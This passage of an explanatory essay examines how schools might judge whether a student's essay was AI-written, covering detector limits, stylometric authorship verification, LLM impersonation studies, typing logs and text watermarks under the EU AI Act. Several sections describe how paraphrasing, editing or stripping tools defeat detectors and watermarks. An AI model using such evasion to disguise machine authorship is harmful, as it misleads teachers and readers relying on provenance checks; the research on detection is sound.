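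A university's students can differ from the writers in a benchmark collection, however. In a class of second-language writers who all summarise the same article, many more of the texts might come close to a chatbot's version, and Garland expects such tasks to increase the overlap. Results also vary by detector. According to Janga and Zhan, false positive rates ranged from 0% to 100% across the 13 detectors tested in *Style as a Confound* (2026), a study of non-native academic writing.

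Only Garland's point about guarantees holds up. Some people may write almost exactly as a chatbot does, perhaps because they learned from one, and no detector can guarantee those writers a low false positive rate while still detecting the chatbot's text.

### Detectors that learn the wrong difference

A detector can also fall well short of the mathematical limit if it has learned, say, to tell news from homework instead of human from machine writing. Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, built classifiers from 30 measurable features, such as the number of paragraphs, the variety of parts of speech and how much a text shrinks when compressed. They trained the classifiers on one of two public collections and tested them on the other. One collection contains essays, news and a good deal of old fiction. The other is broader and includes Wikipedia,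 Reddit and scientific papers.

One classifier trained on the first collection had an F1 score of 96.9 on that collection and 67.2 on the second. F1 combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, on a scale of 0 to 100. To find out why the score fell, Pudasaini and colleagues used SHAP, a technique that estimates how much each feature contributed to a prediction. Classifiers trained on the first collection relied mainly on the variety of parts of speech, while those trained on the second relied mainly on the number of paragraphs and on compressibility.

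Paragraph count mostly reflects formatting. In the second collection, the AI texts that the best classifier correctly identified had a median of one paragraph, and the human texts it correctly identified had a median of 17. Human texts with a single paragraph were therefore at risk of being flagged as AI. In a test of 10,000 texts, the classifier flagged 2,753 of the 3,720 human texts (74%) as AI, and its F1 score was still about 80.

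Classifiers trained on the broader collection lost little when tested on the narrower one. Combining four classifiers trained on the narrower collection raised the average F1 score on a third collection from 64.0 to 94.6. So the failure is not inherent in detection, and these classifiers, which count surface features, are much simpler than current commercial products. The general models that Desai and colleagues tested did well on quite different kinds of collections, so this objection has lost most of its force against those models for the types of English prose in the collections.

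This view remains stronger against detectors that rely on word probabilities. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026), which introduces a new detector of this type, leaves open whether a threshold set on one kind of text keeps the same false positive rate on another. A school that sets an unusual kind of assignment would have to test any detector on honest examples of that assignment.

### Rewriting to escape detection

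Sadasivan and colleagues also had a second model rewrite AI text, in some tests several times over, and reran the detectors. One detector looked for a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that a model's developer builds into its choice of words. The share of AI text it caught fell from 99.3% to 9.7% at a false positive rate of 1%. The share caught by a trained classifier from OpenAI fell from 100% to 60%. Human raters judged that about 70% of one paraphrasing model's rewrites preserved the content well, so evading detection reduced quality somewhat. The detectors and the small models that generated the text are now several generations old.

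Li, Chakraborty and Tewari (2026), in *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination*, calculated how much editing makes detection impossible in an idealised case where each word depends only on a fixed number of preceding words and an editor replaces a share ε of the machine's words. The limit depends on the word choice that the machine favours most strongly compared with the human writer whose habits are closest to its own. If the machine is r times as likely as that writer to make that choice, the best possible editing hides the machine completely once ε reaches 1 − 1/r. That means replacing 20% of the words when r = 1.25 and 90% when r = 10. With less editing, a suitable test can reach any desired reliability if the text is long enough.

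Real models have some very strong patterns in their writing, so r is probably large and ordinary editing probably stays below the limit. However, a text may have to be much longer than a school essay to be "long enough".

The practical results are mixed. In November 2026, *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* reported that its detector's recall fell from 66% to 21%, at a false positive rate of 5%, after minor corruption of the AI texts. Li and colleagues found a partial remedy in limiting how much any single word can count as evidence of a human writer. This raised the recall of Binoculars by 27 percentage points when a fifth of the AI text was randomly replaced with human passages. Together with Opus 5.5's success on texts that AI had rewritten in the author's voice, these results make casual rewriting a weaker objection than it was in 2023. Deliberate evasion remains a problem, since a method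 that fails against one detector may succeed against another.

### From the words to what the writer did

Even a detector that overcame all these problems would show only that a machine probably produced the wording. Schnell separates the steps that lead to a charge of misconduct: the text resembles AI output, a model probably produced it, a particular person used the model, and that use broke the rules. Each step needs evidence that the previous one does not supply.

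In Anna's case, a correct flag doesn't show whether a chatbot wrote the essay or only reworded her draft, whether she or a friend used the chatbot, or whether her school allows language editing. Better detectors have not weakened this part of the argument.

Schnell's own paper is an example. A chatbot connected the original question to statistical decision theory, suggested structures and wrote portions of the early drafts. Schnell chose the problem and the direction of the argument, corrected mathematical and conceptual errors and rewrote most sections, with some language editing from another model. Neither "human" nor "AI" describes how the paper was written, and readers know about the process only because Schnell disclosed it.

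Turing's interrogator could ask questions, and a teacher can do the same by talking to the student. The total variation distance (TV) between two possible sources depends on what the examiner observes, and well-chosen questions can make the sources easier to tell apart than a finished essay does. A teacher might ask Anna why she chose an example, or how her argument would handle a new case. Her answers would be good evidence of whether she understands the essay but weaker evidence of who wrote it, because a student can study a chatbot's essay until she can defend it, and a nervous student can struggle to explain an essay she wrote herself.

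## The view that a disputed text should be compared with the person's known writing

Many forensic linguists agree that a finished text on its own gives little evidence of who wrote it, so they look for more texts by the same person. If Anna's teacher has six of her earlier essays, the teacher can ask how much more probable the new essay's style is if Anna wrote it than if someone else did, instead of asking whether it resembles a chatbot's work. Grant, Mikros and the Manchester linguist Andrea Nini all hold versions of this view. They add that the comparison counts as evidence only if the same procedure gives right answers on similar texts whose authors are known.

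Mikros summarises Nini's theory of why such comparisons should work. In this theory, people build sentences from stored chunks, from letter clusters to whole phrases, rather than word by word from grammatical rules. Frequent use makes a chunk automatic. Since no two people have heard and read the same language, no two should have quite the same stock of automatic chunks. The theory also expects each person's stock to change over a lifetime, which is a problem when the known writings are old.

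### Collecting and measuring the known writings

An analyst starts by gathering texts that the person certainly wrote. As Grant points out, any verification must assume that these texts represent how the person writes. This assumption is very weak with a single known text and becomes more plausible with a large and varied collection. Standard methods struggle with texts of fewer than about 500 words, although hundreds of known text messages can make up for their short length.

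The known writings should also match the disputed text in genre. If the teacher compares Anna's history essay with her emails, most of the differences will come from genre. Subject matter causes a similar problem, so analysts ignore topic words, as Mosteller and Wallace did.

People who already suspect someone tend to notice whatever fits the suspicion, so Grant proposes dividing the work between two people. A case manager deals with the client and gives the texts to an analyst in a planned order. The analyst first sees only the known writings of the possible authors and lists the features that distinguish them. The analyst may not change this list after receiving the disputed text. A teacher who begins by rereading a suspicious essay reverses this order. If there is enough material, the manager can also hold back some known texts and check whether the analyst attributes them correctly.

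One widely used way of measuring the difference between texts is Delta, which the literary scholar John Burrows published in 2002. It counts very common words, such as "the" and "but", which writers use without much thought and so find hard to disguise. Here is an invented example with three words, in uses per thousand words:

| Word | Average of many writers | Standard deviation | Disputed essay | Anna's known essays | Her brother's essays |
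|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 60 | 10 | 70 | 65 | 50 |
| of | 30 | 5 | 35 | 30 | 25 |
| but | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |

The standard deviation measures how much writers typically differ in their use of a word. Delta first converts each count into a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the average:

z = (rate in the text − average rate) / standard deviation

The disputed essay has z-scores of +1, +1 and −1. Anna's are +0.5, 0 and −0.5, and her brother's are −1, −1 and +1.5. Delta is the average gap between two sets of z-scores, ignoring signs:

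Delta = (1/n) × Σ |z(disputed) − z(known)|

For Anna this gives (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.67, and for her brother (2 + 2 + 2.5) / 3 = 2.17, so the essay is much closer to Anna's writing. Without the conversion, differences in "the" would outweigh differences in "but" because everyone uses "the" more. A real analysis would compare the use of a hundred words or more.

Evert and colleagues (2017), whose work Mikros describes, investigated why Delta performs well. They concluded that the overall pattern of words an author uses more often or less often than the norm identifies the author better than the size of any one deviation. A writer with one striking habit may therefore be harder to recognise by this method than a writer with many slight ones.

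### Comparing with other writers

A Delta of 0.67 doesn't show that Anna wrote the essay, because a classmate might score 0.5. The analyst needs to know how close other people's writing comes, and the impostors method includes that comparison. It takes texts by people, called impostors, who certainly did not write the disputed text, preferring texts most similar to the known writings. In each of many rounds, it picks some features and some impostors at random, measures how similar each text is to the disputed one, and notes where the known author ranks. The known author gets a high score only by consistently ranking above the impostors, whichever features are picked. One recent set-up used 100 impostors and 25 rounds.

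*Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* introduced a method called LambdaG, which makes the comparison word by word. It first masks the topic. "The king fled over the border" becomes "the N V over the N" (N for noun, V for verb), so an essay on kings and one on trade unions can have the same grammatical pattern. LambdaG then builds a simple language model from the person's known writing and 30 more of the same size from random sentences by other writers.

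For each word of the masked text, LambdaG compares the first model with the other 30:

λ(word) = average over the 30 models of log [P(word, known author) / P(word, other writers)]

Suppose that after "the N V", Anna's model gives "over" a probability of 0.08 and each of the other models gives it 0.04. The ratio is 2, and its base-10 logarithm is 0.30, which slightly favours Anna as the author. A word that is half as likely under her model as under the others scores −0.30. The text's score is the sum of its word scores, so the habits that Anna shares with few other people affect it most.

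The same idea works with large language models. In *One-Shot Style Transfer LLM Log-Probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification*, Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025) have a model rewrite a text in a neutral style. They then measure how probable the original wording is, given the neutral version and one example of the known author's writing. If the example makes the original wording easier to predict, the two texts probably share a style. Because the result also depends on the text's length, topic and genre, they repeat the measurement using other people's texts as the example and subtract the highest result. In their experiments, they took those texts from the same collection as the test cases, which they concede isn't feasible in real cases.

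### Turning a score into a likelihood ratio

LambdaG's score looks like the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, but it is often too large to be read as one. Read that way, a score of 4 would mean that the evidence is 10,000 times more probable if Anna wrote the essay than if she did not. Barlow and colleagues found many scores between 50 and 100 in their test collections, and one above 3,300. A score of 50 would mean a ratio of 1 followed by 50 zeros, far more than a few pages of prose could justify. The researchers suspect that repetition inflates the scores. The sum counts every word as new evidence, but someone who has used a favourite construction once will probably use it again, so the tenth use adds much less evidence than the first.

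Analysts correct such scores by calibration, which Barlow and colleagues explain with weather forecasts. If a forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on 70% of the days for which the forecast gave a 70% chance of rain. If it rains on only 60% of them, the forecasts overstate the chance and need adjusting. For authorship, the analyst collects pairs of texts, some by one writer and some by two, and scores each pair. A statistical method called logistic regression then finds the shift α and the stretch β that best turn the scores into honest ratios:

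log(likelihood ratio) = α + β × score

If α is 0 and β is 0.05, for example, a score of 40 becomes 2, which is a likelihood ratio of 100.

The usual check on the result is a cost called Cllr, which analysts calculate on further pairs whose authorship they know:

Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over same-author pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) over different-author pairs]

LR is the likelihood ratio that the system reports for a pair of texts. A lower Cllr is better. If one person wrote both texts, reporting a ratio of 100 adds a penalty of only 0.014, but reporting 1/100 adds 6.7, so the measure heavily penalizes confident errors. A system that always reports a ratio of 1 provides no information and has a Cllr of 1. LambdaG's raw scores mostly pointed in the right direction, but their Cllr was above 1 on every collection in the original tests, so taking them literally would have been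 worse than ignoring them. There is no agreed value at which a Cllr is good enough.

Suitable pairs are hard to find. They should resemble the case, but nobody has defined how closely. An analyst with a threatening letter will struggle to find hundreds of other threatening letters, let alone in the same dialect. The ratio also depends on how the analyst builds the different-author pairs, since pairing strangers' writing with the disputed text can give a different answer from pairing it with the known writings. Barlow and colleagues therefore tested a shortcut that needs no calibration data. They multiply the LambdaG score by the share of the masked text made up of words that occur only once, which shrinks the score of a repetitive text. Over 15 collections, from tweets to academic papers, the shortcut beat logistic regression in about 45% of tests, and more than half of its losses were narrow.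 An analyst would still need texts like those in the case to show that the shortcut works.

### What counts as a test of the method

Grant explains validation with another question about weather. Nobody can check a claim about how wet it was on a particular day in the Middle Ages. At best, one can show that the method behind the claim gives right answers for days with records, and even that may mislead if the climate has changed since. An authorship analysis is also a claim about a past event that nobody can rerun. The evidence for it comes from similar cases with known answers, and is weaker the less those cases resemble the disputed one.

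A system's performance can depend heavily on how closely the test material resembles the disputed material. Grant cites a voice-comparison case in which the system's supporters had not tested it on recordings like those in dispute. When Geoffrey Morrison, a forensic scientist, did so, it performed markedly worse. Grant also does not accept PAN, a long-running series of competitions between authorship programs, as forensic validation. The competitions seldom resemble casework, which may depend on a single text message. They also rank programs by how often they classify texts correctly, whereas a court or a school needs to know how strongly the evidence supports each hypothesis.

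Grant also criticizes his own field. Linguists who compare texts by close reading rarely publish a step-by-step protocol, so nobody can measure how often the approach fails. Testing each expert's general skill wouldn't be enough, because an expert who is right nine times out of ten may still do poorly on the kind of text in question. Grant would rather have several experts apply a written protocol to one type of case, such as short emails with few suspects, count the errors, and revise the protocol.

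### Imitation by language models

Comparing a disputed text with a person's known writing has a weakness if a chatbot can reproduce that person's style from a few examples. Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, tested this with the 2024 model GPT-4o. They used emails by 76 employees of the energy company Enron, text messages by 46 people and tweets by 60. They gave GPT-4o examples of one person's writing and asked it to rewrite someone else's text to sound like that person.

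Zeng and Nini wrote four kinds of prompt, from lazy to elaborate:

- a single sentence asking for the rewrite
- a request that the model first write its own detailed instructions, which it then followed
- a role as an expert mimic, with a checklist of features such as punctuation, rare words and spelling mistakes
- a procedure in which the model drew up three plans, voted for the best, wrote five drafts and voted again

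They then ran six verification methods on the results and calibrated every score. Three were LambdaG, n-gram tracing (which looks for shared short sequences of characters) and a version of the impostors method. The other three, AdHominem, LUAR and STAR, are neural networks trained on large numbers of texts to place writings by the same person close together.

None of the prompts reliably fooled any of the six methods. Most of the calibrated scores favoured a different author, and the elaborate prompts did not consistently work better than the single-sentence prompt. AdHominem came closest to failing, with scores near zero, which favour neither the same author nor a different one. The methods were most confident about tweets and least confident about emails. LambdaG and the impostors method rejected the imitations slightly less often than genuine texts by other people.

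Some methods did better against GPT-4o than against humans. On the emails, LUAR's rate of correct rejections was 69% higher for imitations than for real texts by other people. Zeng and Nini found a likely reason in the vocabulary, which was more varied and less repetitive in GPT-4o's imitations than in the target's own writing. Real people keep returning to the same phrases. LUAR and STAR may therefore have rejected the imitations partly because they looked machine-made. This hardly matters to a teacher, but it suggests that a model that repeated phrases more as people do would be harder to catch.

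The study is good evidence that verification can catch a forger who spends five minutes on a text. Zeng and Nini did not test forgers who train a model on the victim's writing, or who run a verification program on each draft and revise until it passes. They also did not test whether the forgeries fooled human readers, and a relative or colleague may accept a message that LambdaG would reject. For each collection, they had GPT-4o rewrite the same source text for every target, which makes the comparison between targets fair but means that the results rest on three source texts.

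Newer models have not clearly overturned the finding. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) tested six models available in January 2026. For each of 100 Amazon reviewers, they gave the models three of the person's product reviews and asked for a new review in the same style, on a different type of product. They judged success with LUAR, using the cut-off that best separated pairs of human-written texts by the same author from pairs by different authors. Gemini 3 Pro passed as the reviewer in 32.5% of attempts, Claude Opus 4.5 in 2.5% and Grok 4.1 Fast in 1.5%. GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never passed.

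Gemini's success came largely from copying. Under a simple prompt, its reviews contained 743 sentences identical to ones in the examples, and a more detailed prompt that forbade copying reduced the number only to 690. By comparison, two sets of genuine reviews by the same people had 58 identical sentences. An analyst who looked for reused sentences would notice the copying at once, but one who relied on the similarity score would conclude that the reviewer wrote the text. The experiment also favoured the models because Gupta and Ishihara chose the 100 reviewers with the most consistent styles out of 2,144, and consistency turned out to be the best predictor of successful imitation.

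More strategic attacks have succeeded more often. Gupta and Ishihara describe experiments in which Alperin and colleagues (2025) used open language models to attack verification programs. At best, 78% of their attempts at impersonation and 92% of their attempts to hide a text's real author succeeded. The six models from January 2026 are also no longer the strongest, so their low success rates may already be out of date. At present, verification seems to work well against casual imitation but poorly against deliberate attempts.

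### Changes of genre and the passing of years

Comparison can also fail when nobody is cheating. Kiefer, Balthes and colleagues studied this in *When Writing Style Drifts* (2026), using more than 150,000 pairs of German texts from a fan fiction website. The site suits the purpose because its archive covers 21 years and the same people write stories, reviews and forum posts. In the main tests, half of the pairs had one author and half had two. The two texts in each single-author pair came from different stories or discussions, to stop the programs from relying on subject matter.

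The best of seven programs was Gemma 4, an open model from Google that Kiefer and colleagues trained further for the task. The best F1 scores for recognising same-author pairs, on a scale of 0 to 1, were 0.89 for two reviews, 0.80 for two stories and 0.78 for two forum posts. For pairs from different genres, the best score was 0.77, for a review and a forum post, and pairs that included a story were harder. Training on a mixture of genres improved results, even compared with training on exactly the combination in the test.

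On a collection in which half the pairs of texts share an author, a program that always answered "same author" would have an F1 of 0.67. A score of 0.77 is therefore a modest improvement on no skill, and far below what a disciplinary panel would need to rely on a single comparison.

The time between texts had an even clearer effect. The F1 score fell from 0.90 for reviews written less than a year apart to 0.69 for reviews written nine to ten years apart, and a large part of the decline came soon after the first year. Scores for stories and forum posts fell by about 0.08 over the same period, though they started lower and had less room to fall. Kiefer and colleagues conclude that in high-stakes cases verification is reliable only for texts written fairly close together. A university that compares a final-year dissertation with a first-year essay would therefore expect some drift from an honest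 student, probably more than these figures suggest, since the years between were meant to change how the student writes.

Kiefer and colleagues also looked for an effect of AI writing tools by comparing texts from 2023 to 2025 with texts from three earlier periods. Performance did not drop consistently, and forum posts from the latest period were the easiest to verify. This is weak evidence that AI assistance doesn't harm verification, because nobody knows which texts were written with a chatbot's help, and there may have been few, since many fan fiction writers dislike AI. Kiefer and colleagues also cite earlier work by Richburg and colleagues (2024), which suggests that AI assistance makes different people's writing more alike, so that programs more often mistake two writers for one.

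### Student writing profiles

The closest test to Anna's situation comes from the University of Melbourne. In *Human-AI Collaboration or Academic Misconduct?*, Oliveira, Mohoni and colleagues (2025) built writing profiles of students from features such as letter sequences, common words and patterns of grammar. They then used a classifier to predict, from the differences between a profile and a new text, whether the student had written it. They chose a simple classifier so that teachers could see which features had led to the result.

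The study covers 506 students and 1,889 documents, but most of them come from an older public collection of English essays by Swedish students. Only 66 of the students were at Melbourne. Of these, 46 answered short questions, at an average of 106 words per text, and 20 wrote software engineering reports of about 1,000 words. The method's AUROC was 0.791 on the short answers, 0.828 on the reports and 0.680 on the Swedish students' essays, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

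GPT-4 then did the same assignments. The method rejected 60.7% of GPT-4's short answers and 78.9% of its reports as not the student's work. When GPT-4 had a sample of the student's writing to imitate, the rejection rates rose to 73.8% and 80%, because it tended to exaggerate the student's quirks and add flowery phrases.

How often the method rejects students' own work matters more for an accusation. The paper doesn't highlight this rate, but its other scores imply that the method rejected roughly one in seven genuine short answers and one in five genuine reports. In both groups, it was about four times as likely to reject GPT-4's work as genuine work. With that likelihood ratio, a teacher who thinks there is a 10% chance that a chatbot wrote a report should raise that to about 30% after a rejection.

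That is far weaker than a flag from the best detectors, whose likelihood ratios on benchmark essays run into the thousands. But unlike any detector, the method provides some evidence about Anna's brother as well as about a chatbot, because it also rejected between 60% and 70% of the texts by other students. The students in the second group had written only about three texts each, and more and longer known writings would probably strengthen the evidence. Oliveira and colleagues did not test essays that a student and a chatbot wrote together, or try the method in a real course.

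It is also hard to keep subject matter from influencing the verdicts. On the Swedish students' essays, one of the most influential features was the letter sequence "nur", apparently because one student had written about a poem with a nurse in it. A teacher who saw that explanation would know to distrust the verdict, which is a good argument for classifiers that people can inspect.

### What a match or a mismatch leaves open

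The meaning of a calibrated ratio depends on the calibration data. If half the pairs of texts were each written by one person and half by two, a low ratio means that the disputed text and the known writings differ as two people's texts usually do. That doesn't prove that two people wrote them, because tutoring, editing, practice or Anna's move from short answers to a first long essay could also explain the difference. The calibration data reflect such changes only if they include texts by the same students before and after tutoring, or in both genres.

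A match can also have explanations other than Anna's authorship. A chatbot given her old essays may have copied enough of her phrases to pass, as Gemini did with the reviewers. Anna may also have had help with the known writings. If she used the same chatbot for all her essays, the new one will match the others closely.

Mikros recommends that analysts treat AI involvement as a separate hypothesis. Suppose the style of the essay is 50 times more probable if Anna wrote it than if another student did. That is strong evidence that the brother did not write it. But if a chatbot imitating Anna would produce those features as often as she does, the ratio between Anna and the chatbot is 1, and the comparison does not help the teacher judge the accusation. The analyst needs a separate ratio for each rival explanation, and a separate set of test texts to calibrate each ratio.

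Schools could avoid contaminated known writings by collecting them under supervision, as Oliveira and colleagues suggest. But an hour's handwriting in an exam hall is a different genre from an essay written at home over two weeks, so the comparison would have the problem that Kiefer and colleagues measured. A school could measure the size of this problem by comparing supervised and home-written work from students whom nobody suspects and counting the false alarms. It would need far more than one class, because even if a test on 30 students produced no false alarms, the true rate could still be nearly 10%.

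## The view that records of the writing process are better evidence than style

A school that collects supervised writing to compare with later essays could grade the supervised writing instead. Many assessment researchers, along with some regulators and universities, recommend something close to this. They think a dispute about how a text was written calls for evidence of the writing process, such as drafts, typing logs or the account of a teacher who was in the room, and that style is at most a reason to look for that evidence.

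Australia's higher education regulator, the Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency (TEQSA), commissioned similar advice from eight specialists. In *Enacting assessment reform in a time of artificial intelligence*, Lodge, Bearman and colleagues (2025) call it "all but impossible" to detect AI use in assessments with certainty and urge institutions to put their main effort into redesigning assessment. The advice isn't binding, but the agency's chief commissioner has written to every registered provider about the challenge AI poses to assessment, according to TEQSA's *Protecting sector integrity*.

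Detectors have improved a great deal since September 2025, so "all but impossible" now looks too strong for unedited chatbot essays in English. But the case for process records doesn't depend on that claim. Even a perfect AI detector wouldn't show that Anna's brother wrote her essay. An innocent writer can also keep her drafts as evidence, while she has no way to improve a detector's result.

### Drafts, version histories and typing logs

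Notes, outlines and early drafts show whether an argument changed along the way. These used to take a lot of work to fake, but a chatbot can now produce a plausible outline and two rough drafts in a minute. Word processors such as Google Docs make faking harder because they save a version history with the time of each change. A teacher can see whether an essay was written over two weeks or added all at once the night before the deadline, so a forger would have to plan ahead.

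Keystroke logs go further and record the typing itself. The best-known product for students is Authorship, from the writing-software company Grammarly. As Grammarly (2024) describes it, the program does not analyse style at all. Once a student switches it on, it sorts text as it enters the document:

- text that the student typed
- text pasted from a web page
- text pasted from an unknown source, such as a private browsing window
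- typed text that the student then corrected with ordinary spelling and grammar suggestions

It also tracks passages that Grammarly's own generative AI wrote or changed. It reads the browser's clipboard, so it can identify whether a pasted paragraph came from ChatGPT or from Wikipedia. The student can then share a report with the total writing time, the text coloured by source, and a full replay of the writing.

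Plagiarism Today's *How Grammarly Launders AI-Generated Content* (2025) describes a trial on a real blog post. Grammarly's report classed 95% of the post as human-written, 2% as copied from a news article the writer had cited, and 3% as "unknown". The unknown part was the writer's own first sentence, which he had brought over from another editor. The error is small, but a student who drafts a whole essay in another program and pastes it in could have every sentence classed as unknown.

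Dishonest writers can also get a clean report. The program records how text entered the document, so if Anna reads a chatbot's essay off her phone and types it in, the report will presumably list it as typed. The replay might reveal the copying, since people usually stop, delete and move text more when composing than when copying, but she could fake some pauses and corrections. An honest student who drafts on paper and then types up the result would produce much the same log as someone copying a chatbot's essay, and one who dictates may produce hardly any keystrokes.

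Grammarly is in an awkward position because it also sells AI rewriting. In the first version of Authorship, text that a student had put through Grammarly's "Humanizer" appeared in green under "Typed by a Human", with only a smaller note that AI had rephrased it. Plagiarism Today's *Grammarly Updates Authorship, Improves Labeling* (2025) reports that the company has since changed the labels. Grammarly's product description gives no error rates. Critics rightly ask how often detectors flag honest writers, and they should also ask how often honest writers produce logs that look suspicious.

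Logs can also be incomplete because of technical problems or simple mistakes. St. John's University (2026) warns its students that Grammarly Authorship works properly only if they follow the set-up steps exactly and their browser allows third-party cookies. Students can also stop the tracking at any time (Tarleton State University, *Grammarly for Education*), and they may forget to restart it.

Records of the writing process also raise privacy concerns. Grammarly says that the data stay encrypted on the student's device until the student creates a report, and that it tracks only typing in the document and text pasted from the browser. That design is reasonable for a voluntary tool but less reassuring when a teacher requires the report, because the student must then give a company access to the clipboard and let the teacher see every false start. A novelist or a journalist with confidential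 sources would have stronger reasons to refuse.

### Supervised writing and oral questions

Supervision avoids most of these problems because someone sees the student do the work. Lodge and colleagues give universities three options: allow AI within set limits, set tasks where using AI makes no difference to what the student has to demonstrate, or supervise the student. They warn that allowing any AI use usually amounts to allowing it for the whole task.

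The quickest way to add supervision is to put at least one secure task, such as a class test, practical demonstration or oral presentation, in every subject and require students to pass it to pass the subject. This fits the way universities already work, but it depends on dozens of teachers each securing their own task, and the scheduling and supervision take a lot of work. Another option is to plan supervised tasks across the whole degree. Lodge and colleagues think this gives better evidence of learning and may need fewer secure tasks overall, though it requires much more coordination. It suits professional degrees best, and there are few successful examples in flexible degrees where students choose many of their own subjects. A third option is to combine the two.

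Universities need to know whether students have learned the material, and oral questioning is better for that than for settling an accusation that a chatbot wrote an essay. A student who can defend a chatbot's essay has at least learned the material.

Supervision limits what teachers can test. Lodge and colleagues caution against relying too heavily on examinations, which may miss complex abilities. Anna can't show in an hour that she can spend two weeks in the library and come back with an original argument. Supervision also doesn't help magazine editors or prize juries, who see a text only once it is finished. They can only ask for drafts, as the organisers of a Commonwealth writing prize did.

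### Watermarks in the machine's own text

Unlike drafts and logs, a watermark doesn't depend on the writer's cooperation, because the company that runs the model builds it into the text. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example "The weather today was cold and…", where the next word could be "grey" or "overcast". Normally the model picks between them using a random number. With a watermark, it uses a secret key and the few preceding words instead. The choices still look random to a reader, but anyone with the key can check whether they fit it.

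Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. Its core is a small contest between candidate words. In a simplified form with one round, it works like this:

1. The model draws two candidates for the next word, using its normal probabilities. They may turn out to be the same word.
2. A formula turns the key, the preceding words and each candidate into a score of 0 or 1, which behaves like a coin toss.
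3. The candidate with the higher score goes into the text, and a random choice settles a tie.

If the two candidates differ, the chance that at least one of them scores 1 is 3/4. If they are the same word, the contest changes nothing and the average score is 1/2. The average score of the chosen word is therefore:

average score = 1/2 + (1 − Σp²)/4

Here p is the model's probability for each possible word, and Σp² is the chance of drawing the same word twice. If "grey" and "overcast" each have a probability of 50%, the average is 0.625. If "Mathematica" has a probability of 99% in a sentence about Newton's *Principia*, the average is about 0.505, so the word carries almost no watermark. Watermarks are therefore weak in factual passages and code. The full method uses more candidates and many rounds.

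The key holder tests a text by recalculating the scores and averaging them. Text written without the key averages about 0.5. Over 200 words, chance typically moves that average by about 0.035, so an average of 0.6 stands out. Over 20 words, chance typically moves it by about 0.11, so an average of 0.6 could easily be chance.

Watermarks have a large advantage over detectors that judge style. A person who happens to write like a chatbot is no more likely than anyone else to match the watermark's key, so the method shouldn't put second-language writers at greater risk. However, a writer who quotes or reuses watermarked text can match it.

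Editing weakens watermark detection. Each score depends on a word and the words before it, so changing one word disrupts several scores. If a score depends on five words in a row, replacing a quarter of the words at random leaves only 0.75⁵, or about 24%, of the scores intact. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that, by OpenAI's own figures, the company's test catches about 80% of 200-token passages at a target false positive rate of 1%, but only 17% after a quarter of the words change.

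These figures give a likelihood ratio of about 80 for a mark in an unedited passage and 17 for a mark in an edited one. Finding no mark divides the odds that the model wrote the passage by about five if it is unedited, but changes them very little if it is edited. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations. Anthropic had published no false positive or false negative rates by August, when The Next Web (2026) complained about this.

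### What the EU now requires

Watermarks have spread mainly because of Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act. It requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable as AI-generated. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply. Both dates have passed, so the duty now covers old and new systems.

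The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* lists several exceptions to the labelling duty, including source code, very short sequences of characters, and tools that only assist with standard editing. The duty falls on providers, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. People who use a chatbot for personal, non-professional purposes have no labelling duty under the Act, so Anna's school decides whether she may use one.

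About 190 organisations had signed a voluntary code on how to comply by the end of July, and CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* names Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the providers. Coverage is still uneven. Anthropic applies its mark worldwide, and its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists supported models as old as Claude Opus 3, although the mark may fail on some older models if a developer changes the settings that control randomness. Google marks most of its AI text, according to Information Age. OpenAI announced in October that it would mark ChatGPT text in the EU within weeks and let developers elsewhere opt in. The United States has no federal marking duty, and California's law leaves out text, according to CEPA, a policy institute. An essay that a student in Ohio gets from ChatGPT may therefore well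 carry no mark. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer controls how it picks words and can leave the mark out.

Removing a mark is also easy. Anthropic accepts that a complete rewrite removes it, and CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, mentions a developer who has released a tool that he says strips the mark from Claude's text. Watermarks will therefore mostly catch people who aren't trying to hide anything, and some of them have done nothing wrong. If a student writes an essay in Portuguese and has Claude translate it, Claude chooses every English word and the translation carries a full mark. Anthropic says the mark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited.

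An accused writer can't easily contest a watermark result either. The law firm ArentFox Schiff notes in its guide *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words* that only the provider with the key can run the test and nobody can confirm the result independently. Anthropic currently offers its test to selected organisations, including educational ones, and OpenAI is starting with researchers. A school that relies on a watermark should at least get the provider's score and error rate in writing and show them to the student.

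The table shows what each kind of evidence would reveal in the five versions of Anna's case, if nobody disguised anything and the chatbot marked its text.

| What happened | Typing log | Questions about the essay | Watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna wrote it alone | Gradual typing and revision | She can explain it | None |
| Her brother wrote it | One large paste | She may struggle | None |
| A chatbot wrote it from the title | One large paste | She may struggle | Present |
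| Anna drafted it and a chatbot rewrote it | Gradual typing, then a large paste | She can explain it | Present |
| A chatbot supplied the argument and Anna wrote it up | Gradual typing and revision | She can probably explain it | None |

The first and last rows are almost identical. Process records are much better at showing where the wording came from than where the ideas came from, unless Anna also hands over her conversations with the chatbot.

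### Who has to prove what

To earn a grade, Anna has to show what she has learned, and a teacher who asks her to do so in person isn't accusing her of anything. But if the school charges her with cheating, it has to support the charge. The US law firm Steptoe advises universities to treat a detector's flag as a lead to follow up with the student, and to let students challenge the tool's reliability.

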